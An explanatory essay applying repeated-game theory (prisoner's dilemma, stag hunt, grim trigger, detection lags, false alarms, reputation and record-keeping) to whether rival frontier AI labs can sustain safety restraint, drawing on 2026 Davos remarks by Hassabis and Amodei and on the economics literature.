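# Reputation, Transparency and Repeated Interaction in Cooperation Between AI Labs

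## Why rival AI labs may race when each would rather slow down

AI labs, the companies that develop models at or near the frontier of capability, compete for customers, staff and investment, and each can gain by having a stronger model before its rivals do. Safety work takes time, and a lab that stops to do it risks falling behind one that does not. A lab may therefore race, advancing at full speed, even if it would prefer pacing, which means advancing no faster than its safety work allows. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of that work concerns whether rivals can sustain restraint when they interact repeatedly and can see and remember what the others do.

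Two lab leaders described the problem at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, were discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches all human cognitive abilities. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought that "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei expected such systems within one or two years, while Hassabis expected them in five to ten, and Amodei told him, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said,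 the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

In a separate interview that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would achieve nothing without worldwide agreement on at least some "minimum standards". The journalist Robert Wright described this exchange in a newsletter that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces in part.

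*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* wrongly credit Amodei with saying at Davos, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript attributes the line to Hassabis, as do Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) and the transcript by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*. The error matters little because the two men broadly agreed. Amodei's doubt about enforcement concerned China. He thought the rivalry between the two labs was the tractable part of the problem.

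### Two games that look alike

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. A lab cooperates by accepting a restraint, such as keeping a safety standard or slowing down, that involves some loss for the lab but benefits its rival and the public. It defects by dropping the restraint to gain an advantage. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

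| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither lab is reckless or badly informed.

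Trust does not help either. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defecting. Defecting therefore gains A an extra 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever *p* is and largest when A is certain that B will cooperate.

The game changes if the payoff from defecting alone is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a lab that races ahead expects a serious chance of a disaster that would ruin it too. A now prefers to cooperate if B cooperates (3 against 2), but still prefers to defect if B defects (1 against 0). This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes: both labs stop, or both race. A's best choice now depends on how much it trusts B, and A does better by cooperating whenever *p* is above one half.

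In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology, and each advance of the frontier raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two labs could therefore begin in something like a prisoner's dilemma and move into a coordination game as their models become more dangerous.

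The remedy for racing depends on the game. In a coordination game such as a stag hunt, each lab needs assurance that the other will stop racing. With that assurance both can stop, and neither has a reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance does not help on its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for defecting or the prospect of losing a rival's cooperation later. A remedy strong enough for the prisoner's dilemma will also work in a stag hunt.

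Hassabis and Amodei's stated wish to slow down if others do is, taken literally, the preference of a player in a coordination game, although Transformer called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would rather carry on alone while its rival slows down, but it would have every reason to express the same wish in public. Wright similarly argued that Hassabis's answer on a pause was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon. Such statements are weak evidence of what a lab would do if its rivals really stopped.

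### Five factors that favour cooperation

Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, gave an early and detailed account of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that in most industries, customers, liability law and regulation push companies towards safe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Competition makes this worse, because a company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too.

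The argument assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

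They then ask when it is rational for a company to cooperate. Write *a* for its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. It should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of their five factors corresponds to one letter in this inequality. When *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, as in the coordination game above, cooperating is the better choice if the level of trust is above (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). The table shows how a modest change in each payoff moves this threshold from its starting value of one half. The illustrations come from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper.

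| Factor | Meaning | Illustration | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that others will cooperate (*p* rises) | Companies disclose the resources they put into safety | Still 1/2, but the company is likelier to reach it |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more (*a* rises from 3 to 4) | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to improve their methods | 1/3 |
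| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less (*b* rises from 0 to 0.5) | EU rules keep electronics with lead solder off the market, so a maker that complies loses little to one that does not | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less (*c* falls from 2 to 1) | A non-standard USB connector fits few devices | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse (*d* falls from 1 to 0.5) | After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the nuclear industry set up a private body to evaluate its plants | 1/3 |

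Changes of the same size make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for defecting alone is 5. A penalty of more than 2 on the lone defector would bring that payoff below 3 and turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Without some such change, trust, the first factor on the list, has no effect.

### Repetition, observability and memory

The five factors do not include repetition or transparency. The same few companies decide how much testing to do and how fast to go with each new model, and repeated games can turn out very differently from one-shot games. Askell and colleagues do discuss repetition and transparency outside their list. They treat transparency as a way to build trust, and they point out that repeated problems are generally easier to solve than single ones, so a one-shot analysis is likely to be too pessimistic.

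But repetition helps only if the players learn something between rounds. Imagine that labs A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter and that B never finds out what A did. B's choice next quarter cannot then depend on A's choice this quarter. A's choice affects this quarter's payoff and nothing else, and defecting is again the better option, in every quarter. A repeated game in which nobody learns the others' past moves is no better than a single game. (In the textbook version a player could work out its rival's move from its own payoff. A lab that loses customers cannot so easily tell whether its rival skipped safety tests or simply had a better idea.)

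Repetition gives a lab something to lose, because the same labs will face the choice again and care about how it goes. With the payoffs above, a lab that defects against a cooperating rival gains 2 this quarter, but if the rival responds by defecting too, both get 1 where they had been getting 3. Whether the later losses outweigh the gain depends on how much the lab values future payoffs and how long the interaction continues. Very rapid progress weakens this effect because, as Askell and colleagues observe, it would make the contest more like a one-shot game. A lab that expects a lasting lead from its next model has little to fear from later retaliation.

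Observability, the extent to which a lab can learn what its rivals have done, makes it possible for the lab to respond. What it learns may be exact or noisy, prompt or late, and available to everyone or only to a few. Capability information concerns how advanced a rival's models are, and a lab can get some of it by testing the models the rival sells. Conduct information concerns how much safety work the rival does, how fast it is moving, and whether it has really stopped a training run. Restraint depends mainly on conduct information, but a lab could know a great deal about a rival's capabilities and almost nothing about its conduct. Even with good information, labs may dispute whether one of them has broken an agreement, because an agreement to develop AI "responsibly" may not clearly define a breach, and a company can fall short without meaning to.

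Memory means that a lab can retain what it has observed, know which company did it and act on it later. Without memory, a lab that caught a rival skipping promised tests in March would deal with that rival in April as though nothing had happened, and the rival would have no reason to change. If labs or outsiders keep a shared record, a company that was never wronged can also take account of how another has behaved. The record then becomes the basis of a reputation, meaning what others expect of a lab given its past conduct.

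### What labs could cooperate on

Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate while still competing on research and products. In their sense, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. Shared safety standards, such as an agreement to run certain tests before any release, fit this description well, and so do incident reports. A lab that tells others how one of its models failed helps them avoid the same failure. But reporting the failure is embarrassing and may reveal secrets, and if the lab keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will notice.

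An agreement to slow down is harder to keep than a testing standard, because it restricts what labs compete on, the gain from breaking it may be large, and a lab can go on training a model internally while releasing nothing. A finding that labs can keep a testing standard would therefore not show that they can keep an agreement to slow down. Yet speed was the subject at Davos and of further appeals in 2026, including Anthropic's call for an option to pause frontier development, reported in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Hassabis's proposal, covered by Semafor, that labs could coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks.

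Several kinds of evidence bear on whether they could do either. The theory of repeated games gives exact conditions under which restraint is in a player's interest, assuming the players understand the game. Models of an AI race add features such as a disaster that would strike every lab at once, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. In experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of information by changing only what players see of one another, but the players are people or language models with little at stake. The history of other industries involves companies with real money to lose, but their regulators and products are unlike those of AI. The most direct evidence is the labs' own behaviour up to December 2026, but it covers only a handful of companies over a few years, and rivals cannot see much of what those companies do.

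## What repeated-game theory says about repetition and detection

Repeated-game theory shows how patient labs must be, and how quickly they must detect each other's defections, for the prospect of retaliation to deter them from defecting.

### When lasting retaliation deters defection

Suppose labs A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section every quarter. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each lab has a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff next quarter counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff in two quarters counts δ² times as much, and so on. The factor combines impatience with the chance that the game ends. A lab that values next quarter's money at 98% of today's, and sees a 10% chance that the rivalry will be over by then, has a δ of 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88.

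The simplest threat is the grim trigger: a lab cooperates until its rival defects, and then defects forever. If both labs follow this rule, neither defects, and each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If A defects today and B finds out before the next quarter, A gets 5 once and 1 in every quarter after that. Cooperating is at least as good for A if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) relies on the same formula. With its payoffs, the threshold is 0.35, well below the 0.8 chance that each game continues for another round.

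B's threat is credible in the sense that B has no reason to abandon its punishment. Once both labs expect defection, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. No threat in this game is harsher, because a lab can always secure at least 1 by defecting. So if the grim trigger cannot deter a lab from breaking steady mutual cooperation, no other punishment will.

Now suppose B learns of a defection only after *k* quarters. A gets 5 in each of those quarters and 1 from then on, and the condition becomes

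3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The last column of the table gives the expected length of the game at the threshold, taking δ to be only the chance of another quarter.

| Quarters until B finds out (*k*) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected length of the game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 quarters |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6 quarters |
| 12 | 0.94 | 18 quarters |

Delay and impatience both weaken deterrence by shrinking δᵏ, the weight a lab gives today to a payoff it will receive when retaliation begins. An impatient lab gives little weight even to retaliation that comes soon. With these payoffs, retaliation deters defection only if it begins before δᵏ falls below one half. For the lab with a δ of 0.88, that allows a detection lag of up to five quarters. If the same lab thought the rivalry had a 30% chance of ending each quarter, it would defect unless its rival could detect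 the defection within one quarter.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, derive the same relationship in a different way. If information arrives four quarters late, the labs can treat the game as four interleaved games, the first played in quarters 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second in quarters 2, 6, 10 and so on. If they respond to a move only within its own game, they always have the information they need when they act. Each of the four games then works like an ordinary repeated game without delay, but with a discount factor of δ⁴. Late information can therefore support cooperation if the players are patient enough to make up for the delay.

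### Racing remains an equilibrium

The grim trigger supports one good outcome, but patient players can support many others. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong form of this general result, known as the folk theorem. In a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure against the most hostile opponent. They do so in an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own plan, and carrying out the threatened punishments is also in the players' interest.

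In the labs' game, each lab can guarantee itself an average of 1, so any feasible pair of averages that are both above 1 qualifies. Mutual cooperation meets this condition. So does an arrangement in which A defects every other quarter while B always cooperates, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. B still does better than it would in a permanent race.

The theorem's generality is also its weakness, because it establishes what labs could sustain and gives no help in predicting what they will do. In particular, racing forever is an equilibrium however patient the labs are and however well they can see each other, because a lab does best to defect against a rival that always defects. The problem also appears in models with more realistic features. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of disaster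 risk. (In *Racing to Ruin*, however, Fudenberg and Koh show that good enough monitoring can rule out a race that runs all the way to disaster.)

One can get a rough sense of which equilibrium is more likely by supposing that each lab chooses once between following the grim trigger and racing forever. With a δ of 0.95 and immediate detection, two labs that follow the grim trigger average 3 each. A lab that races against a grim-trigger rival averages only 1.2, and its rival gets 0.95, slightly less than the 1 it would have had from racing all along. Repetition has thus turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, the stag hunt, a possibility that Askell and colleagues also raised. Trust matters again because a lab does better by following the grim trigger only if its rival does the same.

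By the formula in the previous section, A should choose the grim trigger if it sees more than a 3% chance that B will do the same. This figure rises to 13% with a detection lag of four quarters and 74% with a lag of twelve. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at a lag of twelve quarters, since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.94, but a lab would need to be very confident in its rival to try it. Faster detection therefore helps even where the folk theorem already allows cooperation.

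### The last round and the decisive lead

All of this assumes that there is always some chance of another round. If both labs instead know that the game will end after ten quarters, neither has any future cooperation to lose in the tenth, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth quarter, so cooperating then earns them nothing in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning works back to the first quarter. Fudenberg and Maskin state the result for any fixed, known number of rounds, but add that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate in long games with a known end.

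The usual reply is that real rivals don't know when the game will end. Backward induction then has no final round to start from, and the uncertainty becomes part of δ. This is a good reply for most industries but a weaker one for AI, because a lab that expects the next model or two to settle the contest has a low δ even without a known end date.

A decisive lead also does something worse than shorten the game, since it can put the winner beyond the reach of punishment. Let *w* be the chance that a defector gains such a lead before its rival responds, and suppose that the defector then keeps its payoff of 5 forever. The condition for cooperation becomes

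δᵏ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.5.

With a lag of four quarters and a *w* of 25%, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.90, up from 0.84. If *w* is above 50%, cooperation can't be sustained however patient the labs are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about the United States and China in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he predicted that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because "breakout" would be too easy and the advantage from it too great.

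Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates the problem numerically, again for two governments. They agree to pause frontier development, but their stocks of computing hardware keep growing. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Two years later, with much more hardware, it would need 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, the leader has less time to notice a breakout and respond, so deterring one takes more monitoring. In the main example, the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of the agreement after 18.9 months. That date depends on assumed payoffs and an assumed path of progress, so it is not a forecast. But the same mechanism would apply to labs that stopped training while continuing to build data centres. Their agreement could become harder to keep even if nobody had broken it.

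With dangerous technology, if racing risks a disaster that ruins everyone, a lab that defects endangers its own future whether or not anyone catches it. With a δ of 0.9, continued cooperation from next quarter onwards is worth 27 to each lab, while a quarter of undetected defection gains 2. If that quarter also carries a probability *h* of a disaster that wipes out all later payoffs, the expected loss is 27*h*, which is more than 2 once *h* exceeds 7.4%. But the lab decides using its own estimate of *h*, and a lab that puts it at 1% expects to lose only 0.27, so it defects. The argument also fails if the rival is already racing, because most of the risk is then present whatever the lab does.

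Shared danger can solve the last-round problem. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that results like the folk theorem may hold in a finite game if the game played in each round has more than one equilibrium, as a stag hunt does. Suppose the labs expect several quarters of prisoner's dilemma followed by two final quarters in which their models are so dangerous that the game has become a stag hunt, with a payoff of 2 for a lone defector. They can agree to cooperate throughout, and to race in the final two quarters if either defects earlier. A lab that defects in the last quarter of the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 and then loses 2δ + 2δ², which is more than 2 if δ is above 0.62. Cooperation can therefore last even though both labs know when the game will end. But both must see the danger in the same way at the end, which may be difficult, since they disagree about it now.

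### False alarms and finite punishments

So far we have assumed that B learns exactly what A did, even if late. In practice a lab sees signs, such as a surprisingly early release or a rumour about a large training run, and some will mislead it. Under the grim trigger, a single false sign of defection ends cooperation forever.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose firms restrict output to keep prices high but cannot see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume restricting output.

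In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still punish one another, because overproducing would become profitable if they let low prices pass. In Green and Porter's example, a cartel with a 2.5% chance each week of a price below the trigger and a ten-week punishment would have a price war about once a year without any violation.

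The same logic applies to labs. Suppose labs A and B each have a δ of 0.9 and both see a public warning sign. It appears in 50% of quarters in which one of them defects and in 5% of quarters in which both cooperate. After a warning, both defect for a fixed number of quarters and then resume cooperating. A lab that defects gains 2 immediately but raises the chance of a punishment by 45 percentage points. The table compares that gain with the expected loss and gives the average payoff of two labs that always comply.

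| Length of punishment | Expected loss from defecting | Does it deter? | Average payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 quarters | 1.96 | No | 2.78 |
| 4 quarters | 2.41 | Yes | 2.73 |
| 12 quarters | 4.39 | Yes | 2.51 |
| Forever | 5.59 | Yes | 2.38 |

The best choice is the shortest punishment that deters cheating, which here is one year. A longer one would not improve compliance, because the labs are already complying, and it would make every false alarm more harmful. False alarms come about once every twenty quarters of cooperation, so under permanent retaliation two honest labs should expect about five years of restraint followed by a race that never ends.

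If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, no punishment deters defection. Even permanent retaliation then gives a defector an expected loss of only 1.93. This is partly because a warning is weaker evidence that anyone defected, and partly because frequent false alarms make cooperation less valuable, so a lab has less to lose.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show how far patience can make up for poor information. They derive a limit on the incentives any equilibrium can provide, which depends on how detectable a deviation is relative to the players' impatience. In one of their examples, a signal matches each player's true action with probability π, and detectability is (2π − 1)² / (π(1 − π)). Because of the square, detectability falls quickly as π approaches 1/2. A signal that is right 55% of the time has about a quarter of the detectability of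 one that is right 60% of the time. Players with a discount factor δ of 0.90 would need one of about 0.97 to make up for the difference.

### What survives of tit for tat

The best-known evidence on how to respond to a rival comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament had 14 entries and games of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, a program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport that cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries and no known last round. Tit for tat won again.

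Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring the opponent it was playing. A player can outscore its opponent only by defecting more often, which tit for tat never does. It had the highest average score because it reached mutual cooperation with many different programs. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice" (it never defected first), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy to understand.

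Later work kept much of this advice but dropped the idea that tit for tat is the best strategy. A strategy's success depends on the other entrants. Axelrod had already noted that a more forgiving program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it.

The threat behind tit for tat is also less credible than it looks. If A defects once and both labs keep playing tit for tat, they take turns defecting, and B's payoffs from its first retaliation onward are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets the defection pass, both return to cooperating and get 3 per round. If δ is above two thirds, B does better by letting it pass, so a patient lab would not want to carry out the punishment. If δ is below two thirds, A gains by defecting in the first place.

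Mistakes cause the most trouble. The tournament programs always saw their opponents' moves correctly. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally misread a move or defect by accident, one error starts the same alternating retaliation, which lasts until another error either restores cooperation or leads to constant mutual defection. Over a long enough game, the players average 2.25 each, however rare the errors are.

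Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who simulated the evolution of strategies in the early 1990s, found two rules that handle accidental defections better. Generous tit for tat leaves some defections unpunished. The version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study that sets AI models against standard strategies, forgives one defection in ten, so a run of retaliation between two such players lasts about ten rounds on average. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. But the rule does badly against a rival that always defects, because the player tries cooperation again every second round. The lesson for labs is close to Green and Porter's, that a response should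 be certain enough to deter defection but needs a built-in way to return to cooperation.

### When labs disagree about who defected

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they start and end each punishment together. Labs often have only private information about each other. Lab A may hear from a new employee that Lab B has cut its safety testing, while B does not know that A has heard. If A retaliates, B sees what looks to it like an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, with each lab believing that the other defected first.

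Private signals also create a deeper problem, because a lab may not want to act on them. Suppose labs A and B are both following an agreement, and A privately receives a bad sign about B. If A believes that B had no reason to defect, A should conclude that the sign is a false alarm and that B probably expects cooperation to continue. Punishing B would then start a pointless conflict, so A prefers to ignore the sign. But if A will ignore bad signs, B can defect without being punished. Public signals avoid this problem because each lab expects the other to switch to punishment at the same moment.

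*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that hold for every sufficiently high discount factor, and so do not depend on players knowing exactly how patient everyone is. If players receive private signals with independent errors, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round.

Communication can help players cooperate when each sees only private signals of what the others do. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models firms that agree to tell one another about security problems. It attributes the difficulty of sustaining cooperation to the lack of a common public signal, and applies a folk theorem by Kandori and Matsushima (1998) in which players announce what they have privately seen. Patient players can then cooperate because the announcements give them a shared history to act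 on. Other theorems don't require communication, but they rely on complicated strategies that companies are unlikely to find and follow by themselves. For labs, seeing the same evidence may therefore matter as much as having good evidence.

Cooperation is harder to sustain with more players. If five labs each set off a false alarm in 5% of quarters, and any alarm sends all five back to racing, cooperation breaks down by mistake in about 23% of quarters. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that when each player's conduct is subject to its own random noise, the information needed for cooperation grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. Punishing the whole group for one member's breach requires patience that grows exponentially with the size of the group. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) similarly finds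 that if no single player's action noticeably affects what others see, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

Large groups do cooperate, but they usually punish only the offender. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Quebec maple syrup federation, which has more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their sales and can impound the syrup of anyone who breaks its rules, so it does not need to threaten a price war. Theorems about very large groups apply only loosely to the handful of frontier labs. Still, returning to a race would punish every lab, including those that kept their word, and expose the public to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. A narrower penalty, such as excluding the defector from joint safety research, would avoid much of that harm, but the other labs would have to know and agree on which company had defected.

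## How a record of past conduct can sustain cooperation

Even when others know which lab defected, they need a reason to penalise it. Game theorists have two accounts of that reason. In the first, a lab's past conduct is evidence of what kind of company it is, and so of what it will do next. In the second, others follow a rule that ties their treatment of a lab to its record, without needing to learn anything about its character.

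Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that the word "reputation" often adds nothing to the mathematics. Saying that a lab facing a grim trigger cooperates to keep its reputation does not change the game, and racing is still an equilibrium. The game does change when others are unsure of a player's character, and this uncertainty can rule out some of the bad equilibria.

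### A small chance that a rival is committed

By backward induction, two selfish labs that know when their rivalry will end should defect from the first quarter. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a little uncertainty about one player can overturn that result. In the paper's main model, player B believes there is a small chance that player A can only play tit for tat.

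Suppose B puts that chance at 10%, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *n* quarters remain. B considers cooperating until A first defects, and defecting from then on. If A is committed to tit for tat, B gets 3*n*. In the worst case A is selfish and defects at once, and B gets 0 followed by 1 in each of the other *n* − 1 quarters. B's expected total is

0.1 × 3*n* + 0.9 × (*n* − 1) = 1.2*n* − 0.9.

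If B defects throughout, it gets *n* + 4 against a committed A and *n* against a selfish A that also defects, which averages *n* + 0.4 if there is a 10% chance that A is committed. Cooperating is therefore the better plan if at least 7 quarters remain. If B sees only a 1% chance that A is committed, at least 52 quarters must remain.

A selfish A can work this out too. If it defects, it reveals that it is selfish, and both labs defect until the end. If it copies tit for tat, B has reason to keep cooperating. So A behaves as though it were committed until little future cooperation is left to lose. Kreps and colleagues prove that neither player defects while more than a certain number of rounds remain, leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on. With these payoffs and a 10% chance, their formula gives 63 rounds, whether the whole game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. The bound is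 loose. In one of their examples it is ten rounds, although they expect defection only in the last round.

The result still holds if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A is unsure whether B knows. A keeps cooperating in the hope of convincing B that it isn't selfish, and B cooperates too because it benefits from the cooperation.

Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Lecture 9* that the kind of commitment matters. The possibility that A will cooperate if, and only if, B does helps sustain cooperation. If B thought instead that A might show restraint whatever B did, that would give B no reason to cooperate, since B could exploit such a rival without losing its cooperation.

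With real labs, the more natural doubt is about preferences. Hassabis and Amodei might prefer to slow down if others did, or might only say so. Kreps and colleagues also consider this case, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is defection throughout. Both players must have this doubt, because if everyone knows that one of them is selfish, both defect from the start.

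### What a good name is worth, and why it fades

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a patient player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and can see all earlier play. If the opponents think there is any chance that the player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player does almost as well as if it could make that commitment.

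In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm chooses between high and low effort, and each new customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. With high effort, the firm earns 2 if the customer buys the customised product and 0 if the customer buys the standard one. With low effort, it earns 3 or 1 respectively. Customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. Suppose they initially see a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. Each time a customer expects low effort but the firm chooses high effort, that probability at least doubles under Bayes' rule. It can double only six times without passing 100%, so a firm that always chooses high effort will face at most six customers who expect low effort. Even if those are its first six customers, the firm does better than if it earned 1 forever, provided its discount factor is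 above 0.89.

This fits a lab's dealings with successive customers or job applicants better than its dealings with rivals. Mailath and Samuelson explain that the results weaken when both sides are long-lived, and weaken further when both are equally patient. Lab B might watch Lab A keep to a slow schedule for years and still suspect that A would speed up if B slowed down too, because B has only seen how A acts while B races. Wolitzky's lecture gives an extreme case from Cripps and Thomas. Two equally patient players want the same outcome and each might be committed to it, but there is still an equilibrium in which both end up with almost nothing.

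Noise also weakens the incentive for a lab with an excellent reputation to cooperate. The warning sign from the previous section appears in 50% of quarters in which a lab defects, say by skipping safety tests, and in 5% of quarters in which it does not. Suppose outsiders think that a committed lab never skips tests and that any other lab would. If they are 50% sure that a lab is committed, one warning cuts their confidence to 9%. If they are 99.9% sure, one warning cuts their confidence only to 99%. The trusted lab therefore loses very little of its reputation by skipping the tests once, and has reason to do it again later.

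Such lapses add up. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that under noisy monitoring the audience eventually learns what the player really is, unless the good conduct would have been in the player's interest even in a one-shot game. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine, because a patient player can collect most of the benefit of a reputation before losing it. But it suggests that a lab's good reputation may not last until its most dangerous model arrives.

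Cripps and colleagues conclude that a lasting reputation requires uncertainty about the player to be "continually replenished". A change of chief executive or owner could renew that uncertainty about a lab, because outsiders would again have something to learn from its conduct. Exact monitoring would also help sustain a reputation. If outsiders can see every lapse, a single one is enough to expose a lab that only pretended to be committed, so even a lab with an excellent reputation would lose it by lapsing once.

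### A record that third parties act on

In the second account, called indirect reciprocity, a lab that was never wronged itself treats another lab according to how that lab has treated others. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund set out a simple condition for this to work.

Imagine that labs regularly have the chance to pass a safety finding to another lab. Sharing costs the giver 1, in staff time and lost secrecy, and is worth 4 to the receiver. Every lab shares unless it knows that the other has refused to share in the past. A lab that follows this rule gives as often as it receives, and so gains 4 − 1 = 3 per exchange. A lab that never shares pays nothing, but it receives findings only from labs that don't know its record. If *q* is the chance that another lab knows, the refuser gets 4(1 − *q*). Sharing is the better policy if

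4 − 1 > 4(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/4.

For a record of past conduct to sustain cooperation, the chance of knowing someone's record, *q*, must exceed the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If the benefit were 4 and fuller disclosure raised the cost to 3, *q* would have to be above 75%. This condition applies even if no two labs ever deal with each other twice.

The record must also distinguish justified retaliation from unprovoked defection. Suppose lab A has refused to share, and C responds by refusing A. If the record shows only that C refused, other labs will treat C as they treat A. With *q* at one half, C saves 1 by refusing A and then loses help worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 the next time it needs a finding. C would rather go on helping A, so nobody punishes A, and the rule no longer deters refusals. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) shows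 more generally that if a record can reflect what both parties to an encounter did, it can support any action that leaves players strictly better off than the worst others could force on them. Records of a player's own actions alone support fewer. For labs, an entry such as "left the joint testing scheme in May" would be of little use unless it also showed whether another lab had broken the scheme's terms in April.

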